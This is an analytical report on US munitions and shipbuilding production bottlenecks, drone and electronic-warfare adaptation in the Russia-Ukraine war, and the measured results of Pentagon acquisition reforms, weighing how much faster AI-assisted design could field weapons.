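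Explosives and propellants are a separate problem. In May 2024, an Army official told Roaten that starting up their production took a long time even with funding available (*Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*).

### Patriot and THAAD interceptors

The 2026 war with Iran put a similar strain on much more complicated weapons. Patriot and THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) are the main US ground-based systems for shooting down ballistic missiles. Lockheed Martin makes THAAD's interceptor and Patriot's latest one, the PAC-3 MSE, and had been producing both for years before the war.

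US munitions stocks are classified, so outsiders estimate them from purchases and reported use. The best-known estimates come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Fox News reports the CSIS range for THAAD interceptors used in the first 39 days of the war, and Stars and Stripes (2026) reports the CSIS estimates of what was left in late July, after fighting had resumed. The production rates in the table come from Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, also for CSIS, and Ruhe and Cicurel's *Arsenal of Procrastination* (2026), a report from JINSA, a think tank that campaigns for larger US munitions stocks.

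| | Patriot PAC-3 MSE | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Normal production a year | 650 | 48 |
| Highest official rate with existing tooling | 2,000 | 96 |
| Planned production a year | 2,000, by about 2030 | 400 |
| US stock before the war | About 2,330 (all Patriot types) | About 452 |
| Used in the first 39 days | About 1,200 | 190–290 |
| US stock in late July 2026 | 759–827 (all Patriot types) | 234–278 |

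The official maximum for Patriot interceptors, 2,000 a year with existing tools, is misleading. Reaching it should require only more workers and parts, but Lockheed Martin is building a new plant in Alabama and doesn't expect to reach that rate until about 2030. The company reported delivering 620 PAC-3 MSE interceptors in 2025, over a fifth more than the year before.

Only some of the interceptors produced go to US forces. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) cites a CSIS finding that the United States received 172 Patriot interceptors in fiscal 2026. Ruhe and Cicurel write that the United States has received no THAAD interceptors since 2023 and will get none until 2027. Park found newer budget documents that show deliveries through 2026, apparently because the Pentagon moved its own orders ahead of its allies'. If Park is right, US stocks are recovering sooner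 while other countries wait longer, and the factory is making no more interceptors than before.

Estimates of how long the United States will need to rebuild its stocks vary with the goal. At 650 a year, Lockheed Martin could replace 1,200 Patriot interceptors in under two years if all of them went to the United States. About half go to other countries, so it would take almost four years. Task & Purpose's *It could take the US military 3 years to restock* reports a July CSIS estimate that returning to prewar levels of both types would take a little over three years, or longer if heavy fighting resumed.

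The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) was more pessimistic in September. According to Roll Call's *Iran war has cost $38 billion and counting, CBO says* (2026), CBO estimated, without data from the Pentagon, that US forces had probably used between half and two-thirds of their missile defense interceptors since June 2025, and that rebuilding the stock would take at least five years even with faster purchases. CBO's count starts eight months before the full-scale war, so it includes interceptors used in the 2025 strikes on Iran.

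Ruhe and Cicurel think the United States needs a much larger stock than it had before the war. They propose three and a half times what US forces used in the first 39 days, enough for a war with China, a smaller war elsewhere and a reserve. For THAAD that means about 700 interceptors, which would take around 11 years to reach at the normal rate, or four at the planned rate. The multiplier is a rough assumption (they call their China scenario "back-of-the-envelope"), and a long war could well use more.

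### From an order to a finished missile

Park writes that "the problem today isn't money; it's time", while Ruhe and Cicurel blame Congress for not providing enough money. The two views are compatible because small orders in earlier years explain why few missiles are arriving now, and the large orders in the fiscal 2027 budget request will produce few before 2029.

Park expects the Pentagon to sign a contract for JASSM cruise missiles about six months after Congress provides the money. The first missile arrives 36 months after that, and the last one 11 months later. Another batch of a missile that the factory already makes therefore takes almost four and a half years. By comparison, US radar programs took an average of 20 months to get from Milestone B to the critical design review. The JASSM wait includes time in the queue behind earlier orders, so it would shrink if capacity grew.

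JASSM also shows the benefit of steady orders. The Air Force has bought nearly 500 a year for a decade, and production appears to be at its maximum rate. US forces used over 1,100 in the war, about as many as the Patriot interceptors they fired, yet Park expects the stock to recover within months to a year as earlier orders arrive. Patriot orders averaged 225 a year over the decade. THAAD orders were larger in 2018 and 2019 but later fell, and CSIS's *The United States Is Set to Buy More THAAD Interceptors* counts only 37 in the 2026 plan. A company that expects orders to fall again has little reason to pay for a bigger factory. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* describes yearly variation in orders as a sign of how consistent the Pentagon's message to industry has been.

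Once a manufacturer has an order, it can finish only as many missiles as its scarcest part allows. Suppose suppliers can provide 900 rocket motors and 650 seekers a year, and the final assembly line can handle 2,000 missiles. The factory will make 650 missiles a year. Doubling the supply of motors would not increase output, and doubling the supply of seekers would add only 250 missiles before motors ran short.

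The supply of rocket motors is a common concern. Solid rocket motors burn a mixture of fuel and an oxidizer, usually ammonium perchlorate. An analysis by the data company Govini, reported in Breaking Defense (2026), found that the United States has only one domestic source of ammonium perchlorate, American Pacific Corporation. The company has announced a $100 million expansion. Govini also found that the two main US motor makers, Northrop Grumman and L3Harris, share several essential suppliers, so ordering from both may only lengthen the queue at the same small firm. Some explosive parts and propellants take a year to obtain. CSIS's *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense* adds that demand for missiles is cyclical, which makes suppliers wary of expanding.

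A second supplier of missile motors is hard to add quickly because a motor that burns slightly differently could make a missile miss or explode. Ruhe and Cicurel say that approving a new supplier can take years of testing and certification. The same is true of the sensors in a seeker and some microelectronics. The problem gets worse when designers build the seeker, processor and data link into the missile's body to save money, because replacing one of them can then mean requalifying the whole missile. A design choice can therefore delay production, often decades later.

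Skilled workers are scarce too. Final assembly of a PAC-3 still requires welders, electricians and machinists who can do precise work by hand. Defense companies laid off many of these workers when orders fell after the Cold War and again in the 2010s. Ruhe and Cicurel cite figures showing that 56 percent of aerospace and defense companies struggle to hire skilled manufacturing workers, and that nearly 15 percent of the defense industry's workforce left in 2024.

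The government has started to offer longer commitments. In late July 2026, the Army awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for PAC-3 MSEs through fiscal 2032, according to Army Times (2026). The company has also won a seven-year THAAD contract worth up to $35 billion. Both contracts are probably more useful than a single large order, though they still depend on Congress funding them each year.

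### What the Pentagon asked industry in August

On August 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave defense companies 21 days to submit plans for "significantly faster, more aggressive delivery schedules" or higher production of critical weapons. Oliverio (2026), in *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons*, found that 26 days after the deadline, the Pentagon had not disclosed how many companies had replied or what timelines they offered.

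The companies may have stayed silent because their plans could reveal trade secrets or shortages that an enemy would like to know about. But their silence leaves outsiders without what could have been the best evidence on this subject. If the companies had listed what each extra missile required, anyone could have compared the number of delays that came from engineering with the number that came from tools, parts and staff.

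### Submarines

Shipbuilding is even slower. The Navy has bought about two Virginia-class attack submarines in most years since 2011, but by 2024 the two shipyards that build them, General Dynamics Electric Boat and HII's Newport News, were completing only about 1.2 a year. The Navy needs two a year for its own fleet, and about 2.33 a year to also replace the submarines the United States plans to sell to Australia. After a decade at 1.2 a year, the Navy would have about 11 fewer new submarines than at 2.33 a year.

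The first Virginia-class submarine entered service in 2004, so the basic design is old, but the latest version adds a long hull section for more missiles, which gives the yards more work per boat. The shortfall is mainly due to late parts and a lack of experienced workers. Many experienced workers left during the pandemic, and the supplier base shrank when the Navy cut its submarine purchases in the 1990s. Large castings and forgings, such as those for valves and shafts, come from only a few foundries, and a flawed part can delay work by months.

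The same yards are building the first Columbia-class boat, which will carry nuclear missiles. Its contract called for delivery in October 2027, but a Navy review in April 2024 estimated it would be 12 to 16 months late. Two of the largest problems were delays to the bow section, built by Newport News, and to the turbine generators from Northrop Grumman.

Congressional auditors reported in 2021 that problems with Electric Boat's new design software had also slowed the preparation of work instructions, which tell shipyard workers how to build each part. A better design tool could have helped with the instructions, but it would not have finished the turbines.

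According to an often-cited US Navy intelligence estimate, China's shipyards have more than 230 times the capacity of American ones. That figure measures all shipbuilding by tonnage, and China builds a large share of the world's merchant ships while the United States builds very few. It shows how much industry China could draw on in a long war, but it is a poor measure of how fast China builds warships now.

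In 2024 the Pentagon counted more than 370 ships and submarines in China's navy and expected 435 by 2030, a net gain of about 11 a year. The US Navy had about 296 and expected to have 294 by 2030. These totals depend partly on how many old ships each navy retires, and they count a small frigate the same as an aircraft carrier. American ships are also larger on average. Even so, China appears to be building many more new warships than the United States, and much of its fleet's growth came from building the same few designs repeatedly.

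### The frigate whose design never settled

The Constellation-class frigate is the clearest evidence that factories are not the only limit on shipbuilding. In 2020 the U.S. Navy chose a design from the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri, based on the FREMM frigate already serving in the French and Italian navies. Starting from a proven ship should have shortened the design stage. The Navy wanted at least 20 frigates and expected the first in 2026. In November 2025 it canceled all but the first two, which Fincantieri's Wisconsin yard was already building.

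The Navy originally expected the frigate to share about 85 percent of its design with the FREMM. By 2024 officials put the share below 15 percent. The Navy had asked for a longer hull, American equipment and changes to meet its own standards for surviving damage. Each change affected other parts of the design, because moving a bulkhead also moves the pipes and cables that run through it. The ship also gained weight. The yard started construction in August 2022, before the design was complete, then ran short of finished drawings. Auditors found that the program had measured its progress partly by counting design documents, including some that still lacked important information. By 2024 the Navy expected the first ship to be three years late.

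Here the design stage was the bottleneck. The yard also lacked workers, but more welders couldn't have built compartments before their design was finished. AI tools that redrew pipes and cables and updated the ship's weight after each change could have saved a lot of time. Perhaps more importantly, they could have shown the Navy in 2020 how its changes would affect the ship.

Much of the frigate's design work was needed only because the Navy changed what it wanted. If it had accepted a ship close to the FREMM, engineers using ordinary tools would have had far less to redraw. The Navy's requirements seem to be the deeper cause, and slow design made them more expensive. Faster tools might have encouraged the Navy to ask for more, as earlier gains in engineering seem to have gone into more complex weapons. Even with AI, the program would have needed someone with the authority to refuse changes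 after construction started.

### Weapons designed for the factory

Existing missiles show how slowly industry can build older designs. People who expect more from AI can reply that new weapons don't have to be as hard to make. Designers could choose commercial parts that several companies sell, loosen tolerances where accuracy doesn't suffer, and replace parts that need skilled handwork. A cruise missile with a small jet engine, for instance, needs much less rocket propellant than an interceptor. Designs that are easier to make could raise the production rate as well as let production start sooner.

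GAO found in July 2026 that most of the US weapons programs it reviewed said they had used feedback from manufacturers and suppliers during design, or planned to. These self-reports don't show that the weapons became easier to build. Ruhe and Cicurel want standard connections between seekers, motors and guidance sections, so that a manufacturer could replace one of these parts without requalifying the whole missile.

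Cheap missiles and attack drones would provide the best evidence, but so far more information is available about plans than about output. The Pentagon wants more than 10,000 low-cost, container-launched cruise missiles by 2030, and Anduril, CoAspire, Leidos and Zone 5 are competing to make them. Spread over four years, that is more than 2,500 a year, over four times recent orders for JASSM-ER, the long-range version of JASSM. Forecast International's *War with Iran Puts Pressure on Munitions Inventories and Signals Future Demand* (2026) describes a plan to spend $16 billion on low-cost weapons in fiscal 2025 and 2026. In July 2026, Ruhe and Cicurel were still urging the Pentagon to move the cruise missiles from assessment into production, and noted that the companies had no multiyear purchasing deal to justify new factories.

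The Pentagon publicly showed LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that costs about $35,000, in July 2025, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists it among the weapons that US forces used against Iran the following year. This is quick by American standards, and it shows that a simple weapon can reach combat soon after its design. However, LUCAS closely resembles Iran's Shahed drone, so its designers had a working example to follow. Without published production figures, outsiders cannot tell whether its simple design has also led to high output.

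Cheap weapons can also relieve the shortage of expensive ones by taking over their easier targets. A unit that shoots down drones with a cheap interceptor can save its Patriots for ballistic missiles. Park writes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that there are "no good alternatives" to Patriot and THAAD against those missiles. A ballistic missile interceptor has to hit a small target that may be moving at several kilometers a second, which leaves designers less room to loosen tolerances or use cheaper sensors. AI might help them find a simpler design that still works, but they would have to test it against real ballistic targets and qualify its suppliers before a factory could build it in quantity.

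## Drone and electronic warfare adaptation in the Russia-Ukraine war

Ukraine and Russia build far more cheap weapons than the United States does, and they keep changing the designs as they fight. Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot wearing video goggles usually flies straight into a target. In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones. In 2025, more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPVs, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on interviews with 38 soldiers, manufacturers, officials and other experts.

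Most drones depend on radio links or satellite navigation. Electronic warfare attacks both by jamming (drowning out a signal) or spoofing (sending a false one). Engineers then have to change the drone, and the enemy changes its jammers in turn. The adaptation cycle is the time from an enemy countermeasure to a working response in use at the front.

### How long the cycle takes

The usual estimate is that each side adapts to the other's drones and electronic warfare within weeks. The best-known source for this is probably *Mass Precision Strike* (Bronk and Watling, 2024), a paper from the London think tank RUSI. It found that in mid-2023, a new drone navigation or control system worked at its best for about two weeks and then lost effectiveness over the next four. Six to 12 weeks after the system appeared, the enemy had enough data on its signals to start jamming or spoofing it across the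 front. If the drone flew near a specialized Russian jammer such as the Shipovnik-Aero, this took only about two weeks.

Bronk and Watling base these figures on visits to Ukrainian training sites in July 2023 and interviews with drone operators, technical specialists and the General Staff. They don't publish a list of systems with dates, so nobody else can check the average or see how much individual systems varied. Their figures measure how long Russian forces took to defeat a new drone, which shows how soon Ukrainian engineers needed the next version but not how long they took to build it.

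Other estimates are similar. Breaking Defense reported that experts at an electronic warfare conference said equipment needed upgrading about every eight weeks. In an article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, the drone analyst Samuel Bendett puts the cycle at two weeks to three months, and the journalist David Kirichenko says it typically takes a few months and occasionally a few weeks. Molloy found that major changes to Ukraine's long-range drones take four to six weeks.

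Not all of these estimates are independent. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe*, write that independent analysis confirms a cycle of weeks, but they cite a LinkedIn post and an article by Kirichenko. A later RUSI commentary repeats Bronk and Watling's figure. A government adviser whom Matlack and colleagues interviewed in Kyiv described a somewhat slower pace, saying that Russia often catches up with Ukrainian innovations within three to four months.

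Dating the parts in captured or wrecked drones gives a firmer measure of the adaptation cycle. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* does this for the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136 long-range attack drone. The Geran's satellite antenna has several elements, which together can cancel out jamming from several directions. By mid-2023 the drone was flying with a Russian four-element antenna. A circular eight-element antenna was in use by January 2025, one with 16 elements by March, and a different 16-element layout about three months later.

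These dates suggest two or three months between versions at best, and a much longer gap before 2025, rather than the weeks CSIS describes. A failed attempt may explain part of that gap. Other Russian weapons had an eight-element antenna by March 2024. A document that appears to be a Russian technical report blames a flaw in the antenna's design for a rise in Ukraine's interception rate, from 77 percent in February to 97 percent in May. It isn't clear that the Geran ever carried that version. Changes to software and radio settings do seem to take weeks, but new electronics usually take months.

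### Jammed Western weapons

The Excalibur, an American GPS-guided 155 mm shell, is the most frequently cited example of a weapon that Russian jamming made less accurate. Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in March 2024 that it hit about 70 percent of its targets when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 percent six weeks later, after Russia had adapted. Jamming, among other problems, also affected the Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB), which Ukraine received in early 2024. Reuters reported in March 2025 that an upgraded version was ready to return to Ukraine. The upgrade therefore took about a year, much longer than the six weeks Russia needed to adapt to the Excalibur.

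The American company Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was rarely a concern, so the drone communicated on fixed frequencies. Russian jammers made it unreliable in 2022. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to develop the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate without GPS. Skydio had warned of the jamming problem before it occurred, so noticing it took no time. Most of the delay came between the first failures and the delivery of the new model.

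Soldiers can replace the radio in a quadcopter themselves, but they can't easily replace parts in a sealed shell or bomb, so they have to wait for a manufacturer on another continent to do it.

### Fiber-optic drones

A drone connected to its pilot by a thin glass fiber has no radio link to jam. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company built its first fiber-optic drone in 2022, when jamming was still rare in some sectors. An officer quoted by Euromaidan Press recalls flying commercial drones near Donetsk in late 2022 with hardly any interference. After his unit moved to Huliaipole in January 2023, jamming affected three of its drones within two weeks.

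The bottleneck was the fiber-optic cable, which cost the manufacturer $1,000 for 500 meters in 2022. At that price, 10 kilometers would have cost $20,000, about 40 times as much as a basic FPV drone. He and his Russian competitors bought spools from China, where production of the fiber grew to a useful scale only in 2024 and 2025.

*Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) credits Russia with using fiber-optic FPV drones first. The Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov documented one on 7 March 2024, and Ukrainians copied it a week later. That is probably the fastest adaptation on record in this war, but the one-week figure is misleading because Ukraine had already had a prototype for about two years. Faster design would have changed very little, but cheaper fiber in 2022 might have put the drones into service a year or more earlier.

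The design has since improved. Typical range was 15 to 25 kilometers in January 2026, and Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50 kilometers. In *Speed and Risk* (2026), a technician at a workshop in central Ukraine says Ukrainians put electronics in the hollow core of the cable spool, while Russians fill it with explosives.

Electronic warfare remained useful after fiber-optic drones appeared, so the claim in *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) that these drones made it obsolete is too strong. The spool is heavy, and the cable catches on trees. In the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region, pilots had to fly so slowly that soldiers could shoot the drones down with shotguns. *A shield against FPV drones* (Ukrainska Pravda, August 2025) warned that Russia still had plenty of radio-controlled FPVs, so Ukrainian troops still needed jammers.

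### Interceptor drones

Ukraine recovered its first Shahed drone in September 2022. It could not sustain shooting down such drones with expensive missiles once Russia could launch hundreds in a night. Around 2023, a Ukrainian instructor suggested ramming enemy drones with small ones, but the soldiers who heard the idea thought it was impossible. A Ukrainian unit first destroyed a fixed-wing drone with a first-person-view (FPV) drone in February 2024.

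Production followed about a year later. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in 2025, or around 270 a day, and by early 2026 its forces were receiving an average of 1,500 a day. The 412th Nemesis Brigade, which specializes in interception, estimates that interceptors now account for one in three of the Russian air targets destroyed over Ukraine. Just Security reports that one popular model, the Sting, costs about $2,500, while a Patriot missile costs more than $3 million. However, a Sting can't stop a ballistic missile.

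An interceptor crew also needs radar to find targets in darkness or fog. A member of one brigade told Molloy that success depends on pilots who have learned to work with a radar crew, and that the brigade needed better radars. Making more interceptors won't help much if nobody can guide them. On the night of 24 March 2026, Ukrainian pilots destroyed Shaheds by remote control in the first confirmed use of the method. It could let a few good pilots cover much more of the country.

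The table divides each episode into steps. Some steps overlap, and few have exact dates.

| Step | Western weapons | Fiber-optic drones | Interceptor drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | Weeks or less | Heavy jamming in some sectors by January 2023 | Shahed attacks from September 2022 |
| Design | About a year for GLSDB's upgrade (including tests), up to two for Skydio's new drone | Ukrainian prototype in 2022 | Idea by about 2023 |
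| Parts | Unknown | Cable scarce and expensive until 2024–2025 | Existing FPVs at first |
| Combat trial | Ukraine, 2024 or earlier, for Skydio | Russian use by March 2024, Ukrainian copy a week later | First success in February 2024 |
| Mass production | About 1,000 Skydio drones shipped by early 2025 | 2024–2025 | 100,000 in 2025 |
| Training | Unknown | Unknown, but FPV pilots need months | Unknown, but crews must also learn to use radar |

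In both drone episodes, mass production began about two years after the first idea or prototype. The quick cycles happened within those two years, as engineers adjusted a drone that already worked.

### Why changes reach the front so quickly

A basic first-person-view (FPV) drone costs about $500 and is made mostly of hobbyist parts. Workers can solder one together in 45 minutes. A military unit loses little if a new antenna or battery doesn't work, and it can try a different one on its next drone.

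Drone makers and pilots often know each other. One instructor told Matlack and colleagues, "Everyone knows everyone, we set up a group chat and then find a solution." Volunteers take captured Russian drones apart in private workshops to look for weaknesses. Some instructors also fly combat missions, so they see new jamming firsthand instead of waiting for a report.

Combat also takes the place of much formal testing. In November 2023, Ukrainians found a Geran drone with a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail. The modem probably sent Russian operators the drone's location, so they could see where Ukrainian defenses hit it and route later drones around those defenses. The modem still took more than a year to become a standard part, which was flying by early 2025 and on almost every Geran by June. Russia also tried a Starlink satellite terminal in September 2024 but didn't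 adopt it.

Certification is light because the drones carry no crew and usually don't come back. Bronk and Watling say that rules in NATO countries slow drone development so much that those countries' armed forces can't use drones effectively. They also say that rapid airframe changes make a drone less reliable and less safe. That loss is acceptable for a drone that flies once over a battlefield, but less so for one that flies over a town every week.

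Ukraine also lets units buy their own drones. In January 2025 its Defense Ministry gave brigades about $60 million to spend on drones of their choice, enough for about 120,000 basic FPVs. A brigade facing a new jammer can therefore order a different radio without first persuading officials in Kyiv. The disadvantage is a huge variety of drones, which soldiers call a "zoo". By one count, at least 200 prototypes had been used by 2024, and spare parts for one type may not fit another. Manufacturers have since begun to standardize.

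Training is slower than any of this. FPV courses at Ukrainian drone schools last from about four weeks to three months. One pilot said that a new graduate needs another six weeks to three months in combat to become good. By then, the drones may have changed at least once.

### Doubtful commanders, Chinese parts and Russian factories

Ukrainian commanders were slow to accept drones. A senior army commander told Matlack and colleagues that drones had won limited acceptance between 2014 and 2022, and that senior officers recognized the value of FPVs only after soldiers and civilians brought them to the front in 2022 and 2023. An FPV pilot said his commanders supported further experiments once the drones had proved themselves in combat. His company had one drone pilot in the winter of 2023, and by the fall of 2024 five battalions had 300. Combat results seem to have persuaded more commanders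 than argument did, though these sources all work with drones and may remember their critics as more stubborn than they were.

China supplies drone parts to both sides. Ukraine depends almost entirely on it for magnets, motors, processors and other electronics, although some Ukrainian companies now make at least 80 percent of their components themselves. China has banned sales of some key drone parts to Ukraine. Russia's Geran drones have used Chinese engines, antennas, cameras and modems, and the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, says Chinese help allowed Russia to produce jamming-resistant drones at scale. If China stopped exports, it could therefore delay either army far more than slow design work could.

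Russia has been good at copying drones and very good at scaling up production. It received its first Iranian Shahed drones in August 2022 and agreed about three months later to pay $1.75 billion for the right to produce them. A factory in Tatarstan began by assembling Iranian parts, and a second plant, in Izhevsk, started production in 2023. In the summer of 2025, Russia began fitting Gerans, its version of the Shahed, with radios that let each drone relay signals for the others. By early 2026, drones from every production series had joined the network.

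Ukraine's decentralized system seems better at producing new ideas, while Russia seems better at spreading the ones that work. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* reports that Ukrainian tactical leaders said Russia had moved slightly ahead in tactical adaptation, partly because it records new methods and distributes them along the whole front. If one brigade solves a jamming problem in a week but the next brigade doesn't hear about the solution for two months, the army as a whole gains little.

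### AI in the drone

These drones use AI mainly to guide the last part of the flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and onboard software tracks it and steers the drone toward it. Local jammers often cover only a few hundred meters, so a drone that locks on from a kilometer away can keep flying toward its target after it loses its radio link.

In March 2025, CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If the true figures are near the middle of those ranges, a unit needs fewer than two drones per hit instead of almost seven. Adding a module that costs between $50 and $300 would then increase hits as much as making about five times as many drones.

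The estimate is much less certain than it looks. It comes from interviews with members of several military organizations and companies, who agreed on the figures, and nobody seems to have run a trial with similar pilots, targets and jamming. Some of the companies sell AI guidance, so they benefit from a high estimate. CSIS also says that highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 percent of the time without AI. Kirichenko (2025) starts from that range and puts the rate with AI at around 80 percent, which would mean about twice as many hits, not five times as many. A drone also only has to land within a "reasonable radius" to count as a hit, so it may reach a tank without destroying it.

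AI guidance was still rare when CSIS made its estimate. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half a percent of the almost two million drones it built that year. AI-enhanced drones have since become more common. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that many FPV drones now use some AI but still need a human pilot. It also notes that American weapons have had automatic target recognition and similar functions for decades, but their low price is new.

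AI guidance can also shorten training. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in less than a day, though they still need to fly the drone to the target area. But one company, ZIR System, says that fitting its guidance kit to a new type of drone can take several weeks to a month, because engineers have to adjust each design by hand.

### AI in the workshop

All of these gains come from AI inside the weapon, so they don't show that AI speeds up drone design. There is little evidence on design. Bronk and Watling say that machine learning for aerodynamics and flight control, together with 3D printing, has made it easier to change an airframe quickly, but they don't estimate how much time it saves.

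Faster design may matter most in electronic warfare. Bronk and Watling expect AI to analyze enemy signals and develop jamming methods quickly enough to shorten the six to 12 weeks toward two. The main limits would then be checking that a countermeasure works and sending the new data to every jammer. This is one of the better cases for AI design speeding up fielding, because the product is mostly software and the jammers are already at the front.

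But both sides can use such tools. If every new drone stays effective for only two weeks, a factory that needs a month to build and deliver one will always deliver it too late. A shorter design stage would then make fast production and distribution more important.

### Aircraft, missiles, ships and countries at peace

The Geran drone shows the limits of quick changes. For about three years, Russian engineers replaced its antennas, radios and warheads without changing its basic structure. Then it needed to fly faster to escape interceptors. An Iranian jet-powered version appeared in Ukraine in January 2024, and Russia followed with its own, the Geran-3. The old airframe could not withstand the forces at high speed, so Russia designed two new ones, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, and had to change its production lines to build them. Both appeared in 2026, two years after the first jet version.

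Many missiles and aircraft have parts that engineers could update in a similar way, such as radios and navigation software. But a crewed fighter or a submarine can't go into combat with an improvised add-on that might fail, and no military would accept losing dozens of them to find out what works. Manufacturers also produce larger systems more slowly. After a successful demonstration in 2024, Ukraine ordered more than 200 V-BATs, a larger type of reconnaissance drone, from the American company Shield AI, which could make only 120 a year.

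Kostiuk and colleagues credit Ukraine's uncrewed boats with pushing back a much stronger Russian fleet and keeping export routes open. A country may therefore be able to gain some of a large ship's capabilities sooner than it could build the ship. But the boats don't carry aircraft or hold ground, and Molloy's interviewees describe similar limits for drones on land.

Countries at peace lack much of what let Ukraine adapt quickly, above all an enemy whose jamming reveals a fault the same day. Their rules also put safety ahead of speed. Ukrainian soldiers training in Britain complained that civil aviation rules limited their use of drones. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, notes that the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. He expects that a total war would remove most obstacles to military AI, but that alternatives to Chinese parts would still be scarce, and that expanding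 factories and retraining units would still take time.

Some of Ukraine's methods could work in peacetime. One of Molloy's interviewees suggests giving FPV drones and jammers to the team that plays the enemy in exercises. Bronk and Watling recommend that governments buy radios, sensors and other drone subsystems under separate contracts, because the airframe is the part that least needs to change. If a country bought a million finished drones and stored them for five years, their radios might be useless on the first day of a war. It would probably do better to buy enough for training, keep the factories open, and make sure engineers can replace the electronics quickly.

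## US acquisition reforms and their measured results

Ukrainian units can put a new drone into combat without most of the approvals that the Pentagon requires. If those approvals are the bottleneck in the United States, waiving them should bring weapons to troops sooner, even with the same engineers and factories. Congress and the Pentagon have tried this several times. Typical cycle times stayed fairly flat through earlier reforms. More detailed results are available for the recent ones.

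### The middle tier of acquisition

Congress created the middle tier of acquisition in late 2015, with two branches that each have a five-year limit. Rapid prototyping is meant to produce a working prototype that troops could use, and rapid fielding is meant to put a nearly finished weapon into production. Programs in the middle tier skip most of the formal milestones and the usual joint process for approving requirements. In 2020 the Pentagon made the middle tier one of several pathways in a wider rewrite of its acquisition rules. GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2024) describes the aim of the rewrite as getting innovative technology to users more quickly.

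The services now use the middle tier for some very expensive weapons. GAO's July 2026 review covers 23 such programs, worth at least $49 billion in total, compared with 20 programs worth $44.5 billion a year earlier.

The middle tier has had poor results. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered it with immature technology, meaning a technology readiness level (TRL) of 6 or lower. Some started at level 3 or 4, and at level 4 a technology has worked only in a laboratory. Eight of these 18 programs are still in the middle tier, and seven of those need more development before troops can use the result. Eleven programs started without identifying which technologies they depended on. The rapid fielding branch did little better, and only one of the four programs that entered through it has fully moved to production.

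GAO finds growing evidence that the middle tier does not deliver usable weapons faster. The program to give the B-52 bomber new engines started on this route, and the Air Force now expects it to reach initial capability 14 years after it began. IVAS, the Army headset that ended up in storage, went through both branches of the middle tier. The Army now plans to replace it through another rapid prototyping program.

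Programs can also appear to meet the five-year limit without delivering anything within five years. The Army put the XM30, an infantry fighting vehicle, on the middle tier in 2018, but the five-year period officially began in 2021, when the Army first committed money. The Navy finished its middle-tier work on a hypersonic anti-ship missile ahead of schedule only because it canceled the missile without delivering anything. Measuring the reform by how quickly programs leave the middle tier would count that cancellation as a success.

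These results suggest that approvals were not the main cause of delay in the programs with immature technology. The Pentagon removed many of the approvals, but engineers still had to make the technology work.

But the middle tier doesn't clearly show the effect of removing procedures, because many program offices kept their old habits. Fourteen of the 23 programs had no plans for a minimum viable product, a basic version that troops can use while engineers work on the next one. GAO found in 2024 that some program officials thought this step-by-step approach didn't apply to their weapon or wasn't feasible. It made six recommendations to the services, which had fully carried out none by late 2025. GAO's review also focuses on the most expensive programs, so cheaper and simpler ones may have done better.

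### The F-15EX and the choice of starting point

GAO contrasts the F-15EX fighter with programs that started with immature technology. The F-15EX entered the rapid fielding branch with all its critical technologies at technology readiness level (TRL) 7 or higher, and reached full-rate production within five years. It is probably the one success among the four rapid-fielding programs.

The F-15EX program would probably have been quick under the old rules too, so its speed doesn't show that the middle tier works when the technology is ready. The F-15 first flew in 1972, and Boeing was already building closely related versions for foreign air forces when the US Air Force ordered the F-15EX. The factory, the suppliers and many of the trained crews already existed. Measuring how much the middle tier helped would require comparing the F-15EX with similar upgrades that went through the ordinary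 milestones, and GAO doesn't make that comparison.

GAO asked the services for pilot programs that others could learn from to work faster, and the Air Force offered the F-15EX as one example. GAO replied that these were general lessons about the program and didn't show how to use the practices GAO recommends.

The contrast also depends on when measurement begins. Suppose a missile needs four years to perfect a new seeker and then four years of other work, so troops get it in year eight no matter when the program enters the middle tier. If it enters on the first day, all eight years count and it exceeds the limit by three. If it enters after the seeker works, only the last four years count and it looks like a success.

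GAO's advice to mature technology separately could still save time. In the same example, the Army could field a missile with an existing seeker in year four and add the new seeker in year eight. It would save time by requiring less of the first version, not by waiving approvals. The Pentagon has agreed to GAO's recommendation that programs on fast routes either start with mature technology or develop it separately.

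### Replicator

In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, an effort to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems in the air, at sea and in other domains within 18 to 24 months. It had about $1 billion over two years and no new legal powers. Hicks and Sherman write in *Move Fast and Scale* that confirming a military need and choosing systems to meet it normally takes one to two years, because each office waits for the one before it. Replicator's main innovation was to change this order of approvals by putting the offices on the same secure call. Officials first met in late September, and Hicks approved the first systems in December.

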